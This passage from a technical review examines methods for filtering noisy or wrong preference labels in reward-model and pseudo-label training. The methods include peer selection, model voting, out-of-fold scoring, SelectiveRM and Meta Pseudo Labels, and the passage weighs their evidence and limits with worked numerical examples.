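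One of the baselines may be a copying error. In every category, the standard model's score at 0% flipped is identical to the second decimal to the score the paper gives for a model trained on UltraFeedback with 40% flipped. If the error is in the HH-RLHF results, the comparisons with 66.53 are unreliable, but those at 20% and 40% flipped are unaffected.

The average also doesn't show a loss on Chat Hard, RewardBench's more difficult chat comparisons. With 40% of labels flipped, the full method scores 34.9 on Chat Hard, against 44.1 for the standard model, although it scores 86.2 against 72.5 on the reasoning pairs. It orders about two thirds of the Chat Hard pairs wrongly, which puts it in the same position as the model in group B, and the exchange and the ordering did not correct this. With fewer flipped labels, the two models score about the same on Chat Hard. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF,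 the gain at 40% flipped is only about one point, 61.1 against 60.0.

### Is it the exchange or just the second model?

To check whether two models do better simply because there are two of them, Zhang and colleagues trained two standard reward models independently and combined their scores. With no added errors, the combination scored 68.79 on RewardBench. The two models from the full method scored 76.42 and 77.63 separately, so picking the better one afterwards explains little of the gain.

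They also compared the method with a larger model. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained together scored 77.22 and needed 2.60 times the computation of training one alone. A single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.96 and needed 2.33 times the computation of training one 3-billion-parameter model. The two smaller models used less memory and finished sooner than the larger one, partly because the training step skips the dropped training pairs.

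Both controls show that the method beats a plain second model and a plain larger one. Neither isolates the effect of the exchange, because the control models were trained without the ordering, which raised a single model's score to 73.72 with almost no overhead. A stricter test would compare the method with two models trained with the ordering, with their scores combined.

The full method is only modestly better than the standard model at finding wrong labels. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 40% of the labels flipped, 83% of the highest-loss pairs had flipped labels under the full method, compared with 78% under the standard model. Dropping those pairs would leave about 7 wrong labels per 100 original pairs instead of 9. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the self-selecting model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the exchange finds more wrong labels than self-selection does.

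The method also works in direct preference optimisation, where a chatbot learns straight from the pairs without a separate reward model. Two chatbots chose pairs for each other, and GPT-4 compared their responses with reference answers. Counting ties as half a win, the chatbots won 76.3% of comparisons on average over three tasks and three noise rates. The next best method, which used a loss function corrected for a known flip rate, won 71.6%.

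### Three reward models in a cycle

TREND, the robot method with demonstrations, is a second test of self-selection. Huang and colleagues train three reward models. The first chooses pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each passes on the 60% of pairs in a batch with the lowest loss. The models start from different weights and see the data in different orders to keep them from becoming alike.

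The researchers also tested a version in which each model trained on its own picks, on a robot-arm hammering task with 40% of the labels flipped. It did worse than the cycle, which uses peer selection, but better than PEBBLE, which has no filter. The image experiments gave the same order. With five runs per method, this is useful support, but it covers only one task.

The cycle raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. For every 100 pairs, it therefore kept about 48 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, and dropped 28 wrong labels and 12 correct ones. Huang and colleagues don't report this share for the models that chose their own pairs.

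RIME also has three reward networks, but it averages their predictions and applies one filter for all of them. Huang and colleagues argue that a cycle is better because each model learns its own way to identify clean labels. When they gave RIME the same demonstrations, TREND still did better at every noise rate. The two methods also differ in their thresholds and in what they drop, so that result doesn't show whether a cycle is better than an average.

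### Voting by models that have finished training

Models can also vote on the labels just once, after they are trained. Wang and colleagues did this with the ten reward models that identified suspicious labels in HH-RLHF. Because the models are already trained, their errors can't affect later votes unless the developer retrains them on the cleaned data and has them vote again.

A vote removes mistakes that differ between models. If three models are each right on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 89.6%. Filtering by that majority at a noise rate of 30% gives a purity of 95.3%, compared with 90.3% for one model. With ten such models, a majority would be wrong on fewer than 1% of pairs. But Wang and colleagues' ten models learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of the data, so the real benefit is bound to be smaller.

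The average score gap also helps separate ambiguous pairs from correctly and incorrectly labeled ones. Wang and colleagues trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, while those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The pairs in this second group probably have no clear winner, so flipping their labels would not help. Wang and colleagues soften those labels instead.

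### Scoring a label with a model that has not seen it

Each of the ten models had trained on the labels it then judged, so a wrong label that all ten have memorised passes the vote. Out-of-fold scoring, which extends the earlier method of splitting the data in half, prevents this. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on a different four. Each model then scores the pairs in the part it didn't train on.

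Confident learning, the method behind the Cleanlab tool, builds on these scores. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the models give that class on examples labelled with it. A label is suspect when a different class reaches its own threshold. For example, if the models give the labelled winner of a preference pair a probability of 0.7 on average, a label is suspect when the other output gets at least 0.7. Because the threshold is an average of the models' probabilities, it adjusts when the models are all underconfident or overconfident.

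Wang and colleagues' check with GPT-4 comes close to testing this on preference data, because it used validation pairs that the ten models had not trained on. The results were clear at the two extremes, and where the average gap was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with 54.4% of the labels, barely better than chance. Scores from models that haven't seen a label can therefore rank labels well, to the extent that GPT-4 is a fair judge.

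This method requires several training runs before the final one. Pairs from the same conversation also need to stay in the same part of the split. Otherwise, a model can learn a wrong label from one pair and confirm it in another.

### Models trained on the same labels share their errors

The main objection to all these methods is that their models learn from the same annotators. If annotators everywhere prefer a confident tone, two reward models with different starting weights will both learn to prefer it, and so will five models trained on different parts of the data. In group B, the overlap is then close to 100%, and the second model chooses almost the same labels the first would have chosen for itself. Reward models for language are especially likely to share errors because they usually start from the same pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their two models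 made the same mistakes.

The objection is much weaker when errors are random. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern for both models to learn, so until the models start memorising labels, many of their mistakes depend on starting weights and data order. Most of the evidence for peer selection comes from such flips, including the errors added in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and the scripted ones in TREND.

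Huang and colleagues also tested errors that were not random. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, label clips of a robot opening a drawer, and 36.4% of its labels were wrong. Training on all of them gave a success rate of about 20%, or 40% with a demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. So peer selection can cope with at least some machine errors, although the demonstrations also gave the robot information beyond the labels. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND struggled as much as the method without a filter.

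Another approach is to pair models from different families, which should have fewer mistakes in common. Zhang and colleagues tried this with reward models. A small Llama paired with a small Qwen scored 78.76, against 77.63 for two Llamas and 77.22 for two Qwens. A larger mixed pair, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen with 7 billion, scored 85.12, which was better than two such Llamas (81.23) but worse than two such Qwens (86.17). Mixing families gives at best a small gain over the better same-family pair, perhaps because both models still learn from the same preference labels.

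Training the models on different annotators' labels would address the cause more directly. If each model judges only the labels of people it did not learn from, it can't favour a person's labels because it was trained on that person's habits. This requires a record of who labelled what, and it doesn't correct a bias that most annotators share.

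## Label errors that the filter mistakes for good data

Most of the evidence so far comes from labels that researchers flipped at random, and these are the easiest errors for a filter to catch. If every kind of pair has the same 30% chance of a wrong label, right labels outnumber wrong ones in any large group of similar pairs. A model that learns the majority preference in each group therefore learns the true order. Each flipped label disagrees with the model's prediction and has a high loss.

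Errors that follow a pattern can outnumber the correct labels in one part of the data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and all 300 are in a group of 375 pairs where the worse reply has the more confident tone. A model that fits this group gives the confident reply an 80% chance of winning, so the wrong labels have a loss of 0.22 and the 75 correct ones a loss of 1.61. A filter that keeps only labels the model agrees with drops those 75 correct labels, which lowers purity from 70% to 67.6%. The purity formula predicts a rise to 79.5% because it assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors.

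This can happen without a chance error early in training. An unfiltered model would also order all 375 pairs wrongly, but the 75 labels that contradict this ordering would stay in its training data and keep its confidence at 80%.

### Noise that depends on the clips

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das tested RIME on errors that follow a pattern. A script that knows the right answers flips between 10% and 40% of the labels, and a rule determines which pairs it picks:

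- Distance noise mostly affects pairs of similar clips. A variant called VAE noise measures similarity after a neural network has compressed each clip.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the clips differ in the size of some feature, such as the torque on the robot's joints.
- Margin noise affects pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores.
- Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted mix of the margin and one of the other features.

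Margin noise is especially hard for a loss-based filter to detect. At an overall rate of 40%, it flips every label in the 40% of pairs with the smallest predicted score gaps and none of the others. When the two scores are nearly equal, the right and wrong labels both have a loss of about 0.69, so the filter can't distinguish them. These pairs, where the model's predictions are least certain, also change during training.

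The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five runs. PEBBLE serves as the comparison without a filter.

| Noise | HalfCheetah, 40%: RIME | HalfCheetah, 40%: PEBBLE | Walker, 30%: RIME | Walker, 30%: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 ± 102 | 234 ± 145 | 363 ± 177 | 535 ± 281 |
| Distance | 270 ± 161 | 231 ± 102 | 517 ± 228 | 361 ± 224 |
| Magnitude | 114 ± 68 | 135 ± 110 | 625 ± 94 | 209 ± 150 |
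| Margin | 2 ± 5 | 188 ± 158 | 498 ± 130 | 280 ± 189 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 280 ± 206 | 369 ± 169 | 391 ± 203 |

On the running task HalfCheetah, margin noise and the distance hybrid reduced RIME's return to almost nothing, while PEBBLE still learned something. This is the study's best evidence that a filter can turn manageable errors into a complete failure. However, margin noise depends on each method's own reward model, so RIME and PEBBLE didn't receive the same wrong labels.

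On Walker, by contrast, RIME did better with margin noise than with uniform noise, 498 against 363, but the spreads are so large that the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. The uniform result is also surprisingly low, given that Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME on Walker with the same noise rate and number of labels. If 741 is the fairer baseline, every pattern in the study was harder than random flips at that rate, since the highest return was 663. The reason for the gap is unclear.

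Patterned noise produced a lower return than uniform noise in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. On three robot-arm tasks it did so in 49 of 60 comparisons, and 8 of the 11 exceptions involved magnitude noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognise labels on high-torque clips as unreliable. They also point out that a wrong label on two similar clips does little damage, because the clips deserve similar rewards. A pattern therefore makes errors harder to detect only in some cases, and undetected errors don't always do much damage.

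The researchers also designed noise to get past RIME's filter. Their script flips labels where the wrong answer already fits the model's predictions, so the flipped labels are likely to pass. The script needs the true answers to do this, so it is a stress test and not a model of an annotator. On HalfCheetah at a 40% noise rate, the return was 26, compared with 309 for uniform noise. At every noise rate, the return was lower than with uniform noise on the arm tasks but higher on Walker.

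### Is a filter still worth using?

Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no denoising step: PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final average returns in their tables give 81%, 50% and 28%, so Li and colleagues may have used a different criterion.

The baseline for these percentages is 75%, because each of four equally good methods would fail to be the best that often. RIME did worse than that only on HalfCheetah. On Quadruped, it had the best final returns in 23 of 32 cases. The results are a reason to test RIME on the task before relying on it, but they don't show that any single unfiltered method is better.

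SURF, which adds labels from its own reward model, often did worst. The researchers conjecture that these extra labels amplify the annotator's errors, which would fit the feedback loop. But SURF scored only 396 on HalfCheetah even with 10% uniform noise, while the other three scored between 635 and 655. There is no noise-free run for comparison, so its low scores could have another cause. On Quadruped with 30% distance-hybrid noise, SURF had the highest return of the four.

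A developer who knows the pattern of label errors can do better than a general filter. On Walker with similarity noise, the researchers used the type and rate of noise to find the pairs least likely to have wrong labels. Training RIME only on those pairs consistently beat ordinary RIME. Keeping the safest half of the pairs, without using the noise rate, still helped at the two highest noise rates. In practice, a developer would first have to find out what kinds of pairs the annotators get wrong.

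Peer selection handled patterned errors better in one image benchmark. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) used a trained network to choose plausible wrong labels for tissue images in nine classes. With half the labels wrong, ordinary training reached at best 93.8% accuracy with random errors and 76.6% with patterned ones. Co-teaching, which uses peer selection, reached 92.8% with random errors and 91.9% with patterned ones. This is encouraging, but with nine classes, the wrong labels in a group can be split among several classes, so the right label can still be the most common. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so all the wrong ones favour the same output.

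### When a model does the labelling

Li and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models, to compare images from two tasks, including CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave wrong labels 45.8% of the time, yet the agent learned well from them, with a return of −201. When labels were flipped at random at the same rate, the agent failed completely, with a return of −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images where the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so its labels were still useful when the difference was large.

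The larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, had error rates of 7.0% and 0.8% on CartPole. On a harder task, where a robot arm moves a ball into a goal, the three models had error rates of 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6%, and no agent solved the task. Many errors were again on similar images, but some occurred because the model failed to see what was there. In one case, the model judged the ball to be out of view when it was already in the goal.

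The researchers ran the larger models with only one random seed, so the returns for those models are weak evidence. For instance, the 32-billion-parameter model's labels gave a return of −158 on CartPole, against −22 for random flips at the same rate, but this difference could be chance. The error rates are more informative and suggest that the noise rate alone does not reliably predict how well an AI annotator will work, because errors on near-ties do less damage than errors on clear cases.

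Automatic labels can also reflect the abilities of the model that produces them. Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. To label a step, a program can have a language model continue from it and check whether the final answer is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two resulting errors. A wrong step gets a high score if the model corrects it later, and a correct step gets a low score if the model makes a mistake afterwards. These errors depend on which model continues the solution, so collecting more labels from the same model won't average them out.

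### Filters on real preference data

The wrong labels in real datasets don't come from a known rule, but Yeh and Li's benchmark gives some idea of how well filters handle them. One of their methods trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and drops the labels that agree least with the models' averaged scores. Another drops the labels that contradict a majority of six public reward models. The table shows the average reward of language models trained on the remaining data.

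| Dataset | No cleaning | Filter trained on the same labels | Vote of public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

The public models did better on all four datasets, even though Yeh and Li tried four drop rates for the other filter and reported the best. One would expect this if models trained on a dataset learn its systematic errors. But the public models may be stronger, and the reward model that scored the results may share their preferences.

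The results also seem unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping only the labels that all six models rejected gave 3.27, far below the result with no cleaning. Dropping all the labels that a majority rejected, which include those same labels, gave the best result in the table. The differences on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are therefore better evidence for using outside judges than for how much those judges help.

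### Right labels that look wrong

A filter can also drop a correct label because its loss is high. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) analyses when correct labels have lower losses than wrong ones. For this to hold, the model has to be reasonably close to the true one, and losses can be reliably compared only among examples with the same observed label. The paper therefore averages each example's loss over training and selects the examples with the lowest averages within each class.

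Without such a correction, the filter favours easy examples. *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) notes that the filter ignores many hard ones that would make the model more accurate.

The harm can also be greater for some groups of people than for others. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) applied iterative trimmed loss minimisation to COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, with gender as the group. It warns that choosing clean data only for robustness can produce an unfair model. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) used altered photographs to test methods designed to withstand noise. The models' probabilities stayed well calibrated for the majority group when fewer than 25% of labels were wrong, but for a minority that made up 30% of the data, calibration was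 sensitive even to low error rates.

Preference pairs have no classes in this sense, but a developer can still filter each kind of pair separately. In the earlier example, the model orders the 800 pairs in group A correctly and the 200 in group B wrongly. If the filter keeps the 70% of labels with the lowest loss in each group, it keeps 560 correct labels in A, and 80 correct and 60 wrong labels in B. Overall purity is 91.4%, slightly better than the 90.3% from keeping only labels the model agrees with. Purity in B is 57% instead of zero, so training can correct the model there.

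This works only if the developer knows which pairs belong together and most labels in each group are right. In the group of 375 pairs where annotators favoured the confident tone, the same rule would keep about 262 labels, all wrong.

### Preferences of a minority

Some labels have a high loss because the annotator wants something different from most people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a strong preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Factual and similar errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2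 sample.

When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, standard reward models predict a gap between the answers that is only slightly smaller than when annotators agree. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. A filter based on such a model would treat many of the dissenting labels as errors.

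In the one-number model, suppose two replies differ only in length, and 60% of annotators prefer the longer one. Without a filter, the model's probability for the longer reply settles at 0.6, which matches the actual split. If the filter's threshold *q* is 0.45 and the probability starts at 0.5, the filter drops the minority's labels once the probability passes 0.55, and the probability then approaches 1. If the probability starts below 0.45, the filter drops the majority's labels instead, and the probability approaches 0.

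Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression*, prove (Theorem 8) that a trimmed-loss loop can settle on the group closest to its starting point, even when some of the data are also corrupted. A warm start or a public reward model could therefore determine whose preferences the filter keeps.

Filtering can change the apparent majority among real annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators who answered very inconsistently. This flipped the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that many of the removed answers weren't genuine preferences, in which case the new majority is more accurate. But if some groups of people answer inconsistently more often than others,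 the filter also reduces their influence.

Developers sometimes remove contested pairs before training. The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues restored for their study. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how developers combine conflicting but valid judgements determines which views the model can learn. Neither HelpSteer2's cleaning nor the test of inconsistent annotators used a reward model's own loss, so small-loss selection could affect minority preferences less or more than in those cases. Developers can check for this effect by keeping annotator identities and comparing how many labels the filter drops from each person.

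### SelectiveRM

Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM, a method from 2026, for noise that varies from example to example. It learns from scores for single responses, not pairs. An ordinary filter compares each label with the model's prediction for the same response, while SelectiveRM can also compare it with predictions for similar responses:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, *z*, which stays fixed during training.
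2. The reward model predicts a score for every response.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching the label of response *i* to the prediction for response *j*.
4. It finds the cheapest matching that covers a share κ of the data. Labels left out of the matching have no influence on that training step.
5. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats from step 2.

The cost in step 3 is

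$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where the first term is the squared distance between the responses and the second is the loss of label *rᵢ* under prediction *r̂ⱼ*. This kind of matching is called partial optimal transport. "Partial" means that some labels may stay unmatched, so the model doesn't have to fit them. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates. On HH-RLHF, where Cleanlab flags 39% of labels, the method would therefore leave out 39% of the data, whether those labels are mistakes or unusual preferences.

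SelectiveRM still depends partly on its own predictions. The distances between responses stay fixed, so a mistake in the reward model can't change which responses count as similar. But the loss term uses the model's current predictions. If the model misjudges a whole group of similar responses, a correct label has a high loss against every nearby prediction, and the method is likely to leave it out.

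The matching can even reinforce a mistake. For example, two similar responses, A and B, are both good, but the annotator labelled A good and B bad. The model gives A a 27% chance of being good and B a 73% chance, so each label has a loss of 1.31 against its own prediction. If the squared distance between the responses is 0.1, the program can instead match A's label to B's prediction and B's label to A's prediction, which lowers the loss plus distance to 0.41 for each. Both labels then look acceptable, and the wrong label for B trains the model to rate A even lower.

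The theory doesn't rule this out. For the set *S* of samples that the matching selects, Pan and colleagues prove

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ideal}}(\theta;S) \le \mathcal{W}_\kappa + \Omega_{\text{noise}}(S)$$

The left side is the model's loss against the true scores, 𝒲 is the cost of the matching, and Ω measures the label errors left in *S*. The bound covers only selected samples, not the rare or unusual ones that the method leaves out. The researchers argue that Ω is small because wrong labels usually contradict those of similar responses. This is true of random flips, but not of errors that similar responses share.

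In their experiments, the method predicted the original labels with lower mean squared error than 15 other methods. On HelpSteer, for example, its error was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.080 for Co-teaching. Removing the distance term, which leaves only the comparison with the model's own predictions, raised the error only to 0.065. Across the three datasets, this simpler version kept 84% to 90% of the full method's improvement over ordinary training.

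The fixed distances therefore added little in these tests, but the tests weren't designed to show their main benefit. The researchers flipped labels at a set rate for each class (20% in the main comparison), even though they aimed to handle errors that depend on the response. They acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when wrong labels follow a systematic pattern that resembles a correct one. A shared preference for a confident tone would produce such a pattern.

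## The same loop in self-training with pseudo-labels

The filters described so far choose among labels that came from outside the model. In self-training, the model also produces the labels. It predicts an answer for each unlabelled example, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and trains on them as if they were correct. A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, so where all the labels are pseudo-labels, nothing in the training data contradicts the model's mistakes. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the same loop in object detectors that have to work on a new kind of image.

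If the 1,000 preference pairs from the earlier example had no human labels, the model would write 800 right labels and, in group B, 200 wrong ones. This is the same training data that flipping produced. After flipping, a developer may still have the original labels, but with pseudo-labels there are none.

Human labels add information even when many are wrong. In the earlier example, keeping only the human labels that agreed with the model gave a purity of 90.3%. Pseudo-labels depend on the model alone, so their purity equals its accuracy of 80%. Replacing the human labels with coin flips and keeping those that agreed with the model would also give 80%, because coin flips have a noise rate of 50% in the purity formula.

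### The basic algorithm and its threshold

Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, describe the usual procedure for two classes:

1. Train a first model on the labelled examples.
2. Use the model to label the unlabelled examples, and keep those whose score is at least Γ away from zero, where zero means undecided.
3. Train the model again on the labelled examples and the kept pseudo-labels, then return to step 2.

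The idea is much older than deep learning. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) traces it to a 1965 paper by Scudder, and *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1995 paper by Yarowsky. The term "pseudo-label" came into use with deep networks, after a 2013 paper by Lee.

Image classifiers often use a probability threshold, such as 0.95. A reward model with this threshold would label a pair only if the two scores were at least 2.94 points apart. In group B, where the scores are 1 point apart in the wrong direction, it would label no pairs at first, so training on other data could still correct the mistake. If the gap reaches 2.94, all 200 wrong labels enter the training data.

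A high threshold also limits what the model can learn. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) used a threshold of 0.95 and checked the accepted pseudo-labels against the true labels. The pseudo-labels were correct 94.6% of the time when 1% of the images had labels and 97.7% when 40% did. But the model already classified most of the accepted images confidently, so they added little new information. The paper identifies this, more than wrong labels, as the main limitation.

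Lower thresholds bring in more varied examples and more errors. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) compared a strict threshold with looser ones that adapt during training, in models that label every pixel of a photograph. Under the looser thresholds, accuracy peaked early and then declined. The strict threshold did better in two of three runs but finished below the best of the others in the third, so this is weak evidence for using a strict threshold. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists the main established methods. FixMatch uses one fixed threshold, FlexMatch adapts it to each class, and FreeMatch adjusts it automatically.

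### Confirmation bias with 500 labelled images

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) made confirmation bias a standard term in this field with *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the labels of only 500 or 4,000 images. A network first trained on the labelled images for ten passes. It then assigned each remaining image a soft pseudo-label, the network's full list of class probabilities for that image, and updated these labels after every pass. The method has no confidence threshold.

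They tested two remedies. The first puts at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. The second, mixup, blends two random images and blends their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck has a target of 70% cat and 30% truck. Training on these blended targets discourages the network from becoming fully confident. The table shows the percentage of validation images that the network misclassified.

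| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

The two remedies together lower the error by 38.8 percentage points with 500 labels and by 4.5 points with 4,000. The minimum of 16 labelled images accounts for much of this difference. On its own, it lowers the error by 17.4 points with 500 labels and by half a point with 4,000.

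The minimum makes the existing labels appear more often without adding new ones. With 500 labels, an ordinary batch contains about one labelled image, so the other 99 dominate training. With 4,000, it already contains about eight. Trusted data therefore anchors training only if it has enough weight relative to the pseudo-labels. Too much weight can also increase the error, as it did with 500 labels, where a minimum of 64 raised it from 13.7% to 19.4%.

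Plain pseudo-labelling with 500 labels was probably worse than no pseudo-labelling. Networks trained only on the 500 labelled images had a test error of 43.6%. Pseudo-labelling clearly helped with 4,000 labels, where its error was 11.4%, against 19.3% for training on the labelled images alone. These comparisons are rough because the networks without pseudo-labels had more varied training images and the researchers scored them on the test set.

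Arazo and colleagues also found that the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions during plain pseudo-labelling, and that both remedies reduced this certainty. The remedies did not work equally well in every network. With 500 labels and both remedies, a Wide ResNet, another common design, still had an error of 29.5% because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images. Randomly switching off 10% of its units during training lowered the error to 14.1%, but switching off 30% resulted in an error of 30.6%.

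The researchers chose these settings using 5,000 labelled validation images, ten times as many as the 500 for training. A developer with only 500 labels couldn't have tuned the method this way. The minimum number of trusted examples per batch is easy to apply to preference data. Mixup is harder to adapt because two written replies can't be averaged, so a developer would have to blend the network's internal representations of them.

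### How much trusted data a misjudged group needs

The one-number model, which gives the true order the same probability *p* in every pair of a group, shows why the weight of the trusted labels matters. Suppose the trusted labels are all right and have a share *m* of the training weight in the group, while pseudo-labels have the rest. If *p* is below 0.5 and each pseudo-label names a definite winner, every pseudo-label is wrong. The net push is

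$$m(1-p) - (1-m)p = m - p$$

and *p* moves towards *m*. The trusted labels correct the order only if they have more than half the weight.

Soft pseudo-labels need a much smaller anchor. A soft label repeats the current value of *p*, so it doesn't push *p* in either direction, and even a few trusted labels gradually raise *p* to 1. Arazo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than definite ones. But their training objective also pushes each prediction towards a single class, which may be one reason their network still became confident in its mistakes.

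A confidence threshold also lets a small anchor work. With a threshold of 0.95, the model assigns the group no pseudo-labels while *p* is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the trusted labels determine how *p* changes. If *p* is below 0.05, it moves towards *m*, and the group escapes if *m* is above 0.05.

Trusted labels can contain some errors. If 30% of them are wrong, 0.7*m* replaces *m* in the calculation, and the necessary share of the weight rises from 50% to 71% for definite labels without a threshold, and from 5% to about 7% with one. So ordinary human preference labels can serve as an anchor if most of them are right in the group concerned.

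The trusted labels also have to include the group. If one pair in a thousand has an unusual feature, a random sample of 500 trusted pairs has a 61% chance of containing none of them. In that case, weighting the sample more heavily would not help the model with those pairs.

### Majority votes and a budget for true labels

Recent work applies pseudo-labels to language models trained on questions without answer keys. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that matches it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this can go wrong. Suppose 40% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one, and the rest are split among other answers. Training then rewards the wrong answer, so the model gives it more often in the next round and its lead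 over the right answer grows.

The share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Hard questions are in the same position as group B, and a model can improve on the easy ones while it becomes surer of its mistakes on the hard ones. The paper's remedy is to give more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool. This adds evidence that doesn't come from the model's own votes, but many preference comparisons can't be checked with a tool.

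Another option is to pay for some true labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that wrong pseudo-labels were the main cause of collapse in this kind of training, and tested which ones were worth correcting on a limited budget. It valued a correction by how much the true label would change the reward signal for the model's answers. Choosing questions with a measure based on this idea prevented the collapse, while other ways of spending the same budget did not. Training on only the purchased labels also gave strong gains, so these questions were useful examples even without the pseudo-labels.

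This result probably carries over in part to preference data. Buying a label for a pair that the reward model confidently misorders is more useful than buying one for a pair it orders with low confidence, because the correction changes the training signal more. But as group B shows, the model's confidence doesn't identify the misordered pairs, so a developer would need outside information to find them.

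### Feedback from the labelled data

Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, use labelled data to correct the model that writes the pseudo-labels. They train two networks, a teacher and a student, in alternating steps:

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images, and the student takes one training step on those labels.
2. The program measures the student's loss on a batch of images with true labels.
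3. The teacher changes its parameters in the direction that would have made this loss smaller.

If the teacher has parameters θ_T and the student θ_S, the teacher minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_l\big(\theta_S-\eta_S\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_T,\theta_S)\big)$$

Here 𝓛ᵤ is the student's loss on the pseudo-labels, 𝓛ₗ is its loss on the true labels and η_S is its learning rate. A full solution would require rerunning the student's whole training for every change to the teacher, so the researchers consider the effect of only one student training step.

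"Meta Pseudo Labels" illustrates the benefit of feedback with 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, with only three labelled points in each. In a typical run, plain pseudo-labelling started from a poor first classifier and misclassified half the points, including some of the labelled ones. The feedback exposes this failure because misclassifying labelled points raises the student's loss on them. Meta Pseudo Labels found the correct boundary much more often.

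On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the student reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), a method that trains a network to give the same answer for altered copies of an image. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 10% of the labels, the student reached 73.9% and UDA 68.1%. The teacher also trained with UDA, so the gain comes from what Pham and colleagues added to it. However, the additions included a final round of training on the labelled images as well as the feedback, and the ImageNet scores come from single runs.

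*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* reports that correcting pseudo-labels with this kind of feedback alone did not improve the performance of a learner that already adapted its confidence threshold, and sometimes lowered it. The largest gains came from combining correction with selecting examples by how useful they were for training.

For a reward model, the labelled data would be a set of trusted comparisons. A student that learned to favour repeated words would do badly on trusted pairs that expose the mistake, and this feedback would push the teacher to change its labels. But if the people who labelled those pairs share the teacher's preference for a confident tone, the feedback rewards the teacher for passing that preference on.

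### Correction from neighbouring examples

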